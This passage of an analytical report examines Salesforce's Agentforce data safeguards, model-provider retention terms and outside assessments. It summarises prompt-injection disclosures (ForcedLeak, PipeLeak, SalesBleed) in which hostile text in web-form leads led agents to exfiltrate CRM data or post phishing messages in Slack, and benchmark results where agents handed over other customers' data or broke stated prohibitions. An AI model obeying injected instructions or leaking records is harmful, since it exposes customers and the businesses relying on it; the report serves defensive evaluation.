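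Whether a customer gets this depends on which model it uses. Salesforce's *Supported Models* marks only the Anthropic and Amazon models as running entirely within the trust boundary. Salesforce's partners run the others, including OpenAI's and Google's, in what Salesforce calls a "shared trust zone", unless the customer has its own contract with the provider. Agentforce defaults to a mix of models that includes OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the default may not keep agents' data inside the boundary.

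A model's location doesn't determine how long its data is kept, either. Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, have a data retention rule that still applies when they run on Bedrock. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, requires customers to accept a retention setting before using Fable there. Salesforce's list of supported models includes Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 but no version of Fable, and the retention rule may be one reason.

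### Salesforce data inside Claude

Under the Claudeforce partnership of August 2026, Claude still runs inside Salesforce, through Bedrock. The partnership also includes a new product, Salesforce in Claude, which is designed to send data out of Salesforce to Claude. It is a plugin for salespeople that runs in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's application for office work.

Salesforce controls this mainly through permissions. Claude connects through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking AI systems to other software. Salesforce (2026) said when it announced these servers in April 2026 that every transaction runs as the logged-in user. Patrick Stokes, a Salesforce president, likewise told Nuñez (2026), in *Salesforce just put its entire CRM inside Claude*, that if a seller can't see a record, Claude can't read or change it through that seller's connection. Claude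 also waits for the seller's approval before updating Salesforce, according to Anthropic's *Salesforce in Claude*, which announced the beta on September 15.

This is a real limit, but it carries over any mistakes in the existing permissions. Stokes estimated that planning a seller's day could take "10,000 clicks" in Salesforce and 30 seconds in Claude. A seller with access to too many records might never have opened most of them, while Claude can go through them in one request. Forrester's *Claudeforce* advises companies to check their Salesforce security model first. It also tells regulated businesses to wait for now because, without more tuning, Claude Cowork won't follow sales workflows built for compliance.

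Forrester describes the partnership as combining Claude with the Trust Layer. Salesforce's *Claudeforce* gives a narrower explanation, basing trust on permissions and business rules without mentioning masking or toxicity scores. The page does offer "zero data retention on Sonnet, Opus and Haiku", three families of Claude models, but it doesn't name Fable.

That omission fits Anthropic's terms, which matter because customers contract with Anthropic separately for the model. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and replies from Fable and Mythos for at least 30 days by default, on every platform. Automated systems check them for harmful content, since some misuse shows up only across many requests. By default, zero retention isn't available at all in a Claude Enterprise organisation whose members can use these models. So a company that gives its staff Fable could lose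 zero retention on Opus as well, unless it has a special arrangement.

Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that Anthropic partly relaxed its retention requirement after talking to more than 100 business customers, many of whom found retention difficult to accept. Eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention for a limited time.

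Even for older models, a buyer should get the promise in writing. Anthropic says its zero retention agreements cover its API and products that use a company's API key. They exclude beta products and Claude for Work, its subscription for businesses, unless Anthropic has explicitly agreed otherwise. Salesforce in Claude launched as a beta. Salesforce's offer may well rest on such an agreement, but the sentence on its web page doesn't give the terms. Anthropic's agreements also let it keep data when the law requires it or to combat misuse, and it keeps the results of its safety checks in any case.

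Claude Tag, another part of the partnership, puts Claude into Slack channels as a shared assistant and has its own retention default. Anthropic keeps the content for 30 days but offers zero retention to businesses that ask, according to Tech Trenches' *Salesforce Locked Slack for Privacy, Then Opened It for a Partner* (2026).

Anthropic's longer-term answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system it planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026. Channel Insider's *Claudeforce Turns Claude Into a New Front Door for Salesforce* reports that Anthropic and Salesforce are developing it to protect Salesforce data in Claudeforce too. The records needed for safety monitoring would sit in cloud storage that the customer controls. Anthropic would no longer hold them, but the customer would have another store of sensitive text to secure.

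## What have assessments of the safeguards found?

Most assessments relevant to the Einstein Trust Layer examined something related to it rather than the layer itself. Two researchers compared Salesforce's data retention promises with Microsoft's by reading the companies' documents. Security firms attacked Agentforce agents. Salesforce researchers measured how well language models do CRM work in test environments that did not use the layer.

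### Retention and masking on paper

Shrivastava and Gupta (2025) compare Agentforce with Microsoft Copilot in *Zero Data Retention in LLM-based Enterprise AI Assistants*. They define retention risk as the likelihood that data persists in logs, caches or storage after processing, with zero as the ideal, but they don't estimate it for either product. They rely on the companies' own literature and leave testing to future research. Their finding that both products achieve zero retention, Salesforce through contracts and Microsoft through its Azure cloud policies, therefore mostly repeats the companies' promises.

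The comparison makes one useful point, which is that Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own cloud, while Salesforce sends prompts to outside providers and depends on their compliance. Shrivastava and Gupta think this may give Microsoft "a slight edge in oversight." That seems right for the OpenAI models that Agentforce still uses by default, but less so for Claude, which Salesforce now runs inside its trust boundary.

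The paper, a document review, also wrongly presents masking as part of Agentforce and gives a worked example, although Salesforce had already switched masking off for agents. It says the Trust Layer adds a delay of 200 to 500 milliseconds but doesn't explain where the figure comes from.

The paper defines zero retention as keeping no trace of a user's data after the interaction, yet Shrivastava and Gupta report that Salesforce keeps audit and feedback data for 30 days. By that definition, Agentforce doesn't have zero retention when the audit trail is on, so the paper's verdict is more lenient than its definition.

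None of the assessments in this section measured how often masking misses a personal detail, and none checked whether a provider had deleted its copy of a prompt. Masking would be fairly easy to test. According to Shrivastava and Gupta, the audit trail includes both the original prompt and the masked one, so a company could put known names and numbers into a few thousand prompts and count how many were left unmasked. This would work only for features where masking still runs. Testing deletion would be much harder because it would require access to the provider's systems.

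### Attacks on agents

In September 2025 Noma Security disclosed ForcedLeak, a flaw that could have let an outsider extract CRM data from Agentforce through prompt injection. It affected companies that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead, a standard Salesforce feature that turns enquiries from a public web form into sales records. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reported that the data at risk included customers' contact details, sales pipelines and internal communications. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* gave the flaw's severity score as 9.4 out of 10, raised from an initial 9.1. The score measures how much harm an attack could do, not whether one took place.

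Noma reported the flaw on July 28, and Salesforce had a fix in place by September 8, according to Nudge Security's *ForcedLeak indirect prompt injection in Salesforce Agentforce* (2025). Salesforce took back control of an expired web domain that its settings still trusted. It also began blocking agents from sending output to any web address outside an approved list, a control it calls Trusted URLs. Salesforce told Infosecurity Magazine that prompt injection is "a complex and evolving area" and promised to keep investing in security controls.

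In an alert to customers, Salesforce said that the approved list protects against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). So the fix blocks one way out for the data, but an attacker may still manage to redirect the agent.

Capsule Security, another security company, disclosed a similar flaw in April 2026, named PipeLeak, that put records of prospective customers (lead data) at risk. Salesforce patched it, and Microsoft patched a comparable flaw in Copilot, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026). Salesforce called the route by which the data left "configuration-specific", which puts some of the responsibility on how a customer sets up its agents. Capsule disputed that description, according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection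 tricks* (2026).

Salesforce also made human confirmation the default before an agent sends an email, according to Claw Times, a minor outlet relaying a report by VentureBeat. If that report is right, Salesforce is now using human review, which Benioff offered in 2023 as a guard against false statements, to guard against theft. Adversa AI's *Salesforce Agentforce Agent Security Risks*, an undated page by a security vendor, warns that custom agent actions can send email without confirmation unless the company turns it on for each action, though the page may predate the change.

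The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, classes PipeLeak as realised harm and says attackers exploited the flaws "in practice". An AI system generated that text. But the other reports describe a demonstration by researchers, and none names a company that lost data.

### What happened to the link block

Less than a year after the approved list of web addresses was introduced, a third security company, Zenity, found a way around it. On September 24, 2026, Zenity published SalesBleed, a set of flaws that let attackers extract data from Agentforce. The attacker did not need to log in to Salesforce or get an employee to click on anything. Zenity's demonstration extracted company names and deal sizes. In a typical set-up, it could have reached anything else the agent could look up, including customers' accounts and contacts,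 according to Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*.

The agent could also post phishing messages in a company's internal Slack channels. 三村 (2026) points out in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, a report on a Japanese security news site, that employees have reason to trust the sender of such a message. Zenity told Salesforce about the flaws on June 1. Salesforce closed the gap in the link block in mid-August, and by September 21 it had begun requiring the user to approve Slack posts. 三村 found no public evidence that anyone had used the flaws in a real attack.

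In an earlier presentation at the Black Hat USA conference, Zenity named Salesforce Einstein, ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products it could attack, according to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*. The weakness is therefore industry-wide. Itay Ravia, head of the research group Aim Labs, told The Hacker News that such flaws are "endemic to RAG-based agents." RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is a common form of grounding.

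If Ravia is right, Benioff's main remedy for hallucinations makes this problem worse. Some company records contain text that strangers wrote, and each one the agent reads gives a stranger another chance to instruct it.

Zero retention and the encryption between Salesforce and the provider don't prevent these attacks, because the data leaves through the agent's own output. This can happen even if the provider deletes everything on time, as promised.

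Masking would also be a poor defence even if Salesforce hadn't turned it off for agents. PromptArmor lists ten kinds of personal detail that the layer can recognise by pattern, including names, phone numbers, passports and company names. Deal sizes aren't on the list, so in Zenity's demonstration pattern-based masking might have hidden who the customers were but not what they were paying, unless the company had labelled that field as sensitive. Masking also might not protect details sent out in a reply, because the layer restores them first.

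Narrower access would limit the damage. 三村 reports that in Zenity's test environment, the agent that handled new leads could also read the records of existing customers, using permissions it legitimately had. A company that gives each agent only the records its task requires will lose less when an injection succeeds, whether or not the model detects the injection.

PromptArmor, which sells security services that include monitoring its clients' AI suppliers, gives the most favourable outside account of Salesforce's defences. It calls the removal of unapproved links "a powerful defense" because several known attacks work only if a link to an outside address stays in the agent's output. It describes how the control works but gives no test results. It limits the claim to Agentforce's chat inside the Salesforce web app, which is sensible because one of Zenity's routes ran through Slack.

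According to PromptArmor, Salesforce's settings put masking under the Einstein Trust Layer but give Trusted URLs its own page. Trusted URLs, the control Salesforce used after ForcedLeak, is therefore arguably not part of the Trust Layer. The layer does include an optional tool for detecting prompt injection, which is the setting most directly aimed at the problem. The tool was in beta when PromptArmor wrote, and PromptArmor infers from the beta terms that Salesforce "appears to train AI on customer data" when a company turns it on.

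PromptArmor doesn't quote the clause it has in mind, so its inference is a reason to read the terms before switching the tool on, but not yet an established fact about Salesforce. The inference wouldn't necessarily contradict Salesforce's 2025 statement that it didn't train generative models on customer data. An injection detector sorts text into safe and suspicious, which doesn't require a generative model, and a customer who accepts beta terms may have opted in. If the inference is right, a company would still give up some privacy to get better protection against manipulation.

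These attacks were tests of Agentforce, which the Trust Layer covers, and no control in the layer stopped them. That is some evidence against relying on prompt defense, the layer's standing instructions. But the researchers were looking for a way through, and they didn't try the layer's controls one by one or count how often each worked. Their results therefore show that an attack is possible, but not how often the controls fail. Adversa AI states that nobody has published independent adversarial testing of the boundary within which Agentforce carries out its actions.

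Noma, Capsule and Zenity have a commercial interest in alarming findings, as PromptArmor does. But Salesforce changed its product after each of the three companies' findings, so their claims are not the only evidence.

In 2025, attackers stole Salesforce customers' data through third-party apps that the customers had connected to their Salesforce accounts. The thefts didn't depend on a language model misreading anything, and the Trust Layer doesn't govern those connections, so the thefts are not evidence about the AI safeguards. They are, however, a fair reason to ask how safe data is with Salesforce and its partners.

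### Salesforce's own tests

Salesforce's researchers published the most detailed numbers, some of which are unflattering. For *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) built two fictional companies inside a Salesforce test account, one selling to businesses and one to consumers, with about 84,000 invented records in total. They tested nine language models on 19 kinds of task, such as routing a service case or checking a sales quote against company policy. The models could search the records directly.

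In the researchers' headline results from May 2025, the best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 58% of tasks when the request came in a single message and 35% when it had to get the details from a simulated user. Two months later, Benioff put accuracy with Salesforce's data at about 90%. The models in the test had the company's data, so the results suggest that access to records wasn't enough by itself. The results don't refute Benioff, though, because the models lacked whatever Agentforce adds to the data, and the tasks may have been harder than an average customer's.

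Huang and colleagues also asked for information the models should have refused to give, such as another customer's email address or order details, internal sales figures, and confidential company knowledge like unpublished pricing strategies. A second language model judged whether each reply was a refusal.

Under ordinary instructions, the models almost never refused requests for sensitive information. In the business-to-business version, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 0.4% of them, or one in 240. When the researchers added an explicit instruction to decline such requests, Gemini's refusal rate rose to 24.2%, but its success on two kinds of legitimate customer-facing task fell from 38.8% to 33.1%.

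The cost varied a good deal between models:

| Model (single-message requests) | Refusals before | Refusals after | Task success before | Task success after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4% | 24.2% | 38.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 34.2% | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 62.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0% | 1.7% | 20.6% | 22.5% |

GPT-4o mini refused most often, and its task performance didn't fall, though it was already very low. Llama 4 Maverick mostly failed to follow the instruction. The instruction generally worked less well in longer conversations, where GPT-4o mini's refusal rate dropped to 47.9%. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model focused on the conversation gives less weight to the instruction.

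These models are old now, so their refusal rates shouldn't be used as estimates for current models. The test also bypassed the Trust Layer. It is still relevant because the added instruction is the same sort of measure as prompt defense. Even in the best result, the instruction failed more than a third of the time, with no attacker trying to disguise the request.

The test gave every model free access to the records, including those it was supposed to keep from the person asking. A well-configured Agentforce agent shouldn't have that access. So the near-zero refusal rate is a stronger reason to restrict agents' permissions than to expect leaks in Agentforce. If an agent can open another customer's order, it would be unwise to rely on the model to withhold it.

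### Breaking no rules and doing the job

Salesforce's researchers returned to the subject on December 2, 2026, with *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), which tested sixteen systems on 555 tasks in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records. It also checks what the agent did, whereas the earlier benchmark mostly graded answers. An agent passes a task only if it meets all the task's declared requirements, which can include taking the right actions in the right order and leaving other records alone.

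In one example, an agent processed a $15.50 purchase twice. Its reply to the customer was fine, and the checks on its actions and their order found no problem. Only a check of the final records caught the error, because they showed the customer with 310 loyalty points instead of 155. Across the sixteen systems, 650 runs passed the check on the reply but failed the task.

Strict success ranged from 64.3% to 83.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest, and the top eight systems were within three points of each other. Customer support was by far the hardest area, averaging 56.4%, which is awkward for Salesforce because Benioff has promoted Agentforce most heavily for customer service. No system reached the 93% that he claimed for Salesforce's agents in 2025, though he did not define that figure and it may have measured something else.

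Some tasks included explicit prohibitions, such as against taking a particular action, changing a protected record, or using another customer's identifying details. On these tasks the systems passed the prohibition checks in 91.2% of trials but met every requirement in 66.8%, compared with 82.1% on tasks without prohibitions.

The 91.2% figure is the closest to what people usually mean by a safe agent, but an agent that did nothing would pass every prohibition check. In about a quarter of the trials, the agent broke no prohibition but still got the job wrong. It failed a prohibition check in 8.8% of trials. Some of those failures were attempts that the software blocked, so the share that would have caused damage is probably lower. Even a small part of 8.8% would still be a lot of incidents for a company handling thousands of requests a day.

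The tasks with prohibitions may be harder for other reasons, so the lower success rate doesn't show that the prohibitions made the agents perform worse.

Gemini 3.8 Flash was also inconsistent when the test was repeated. It averaged 85.5% over three rounds but succeeded in all three on only 78.2% of the tasks. A company that tried such an agent only once on each of its procedures would overestimate its reliability.

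Banerjee and colleagues used invented records and a simulated back end instead of a live Salesforce system. Their agent had a fixed structure that limited which tools it could use at each step, which is closer to how companies build agents than the free searching in the 2025 test. The benchmark didn't run prompts through the Trust Layer's masking or score replies with its toxicity detector, but doing so wouldn't have mattered much, since a toxicity score can't catch a second charge for the same purchase.
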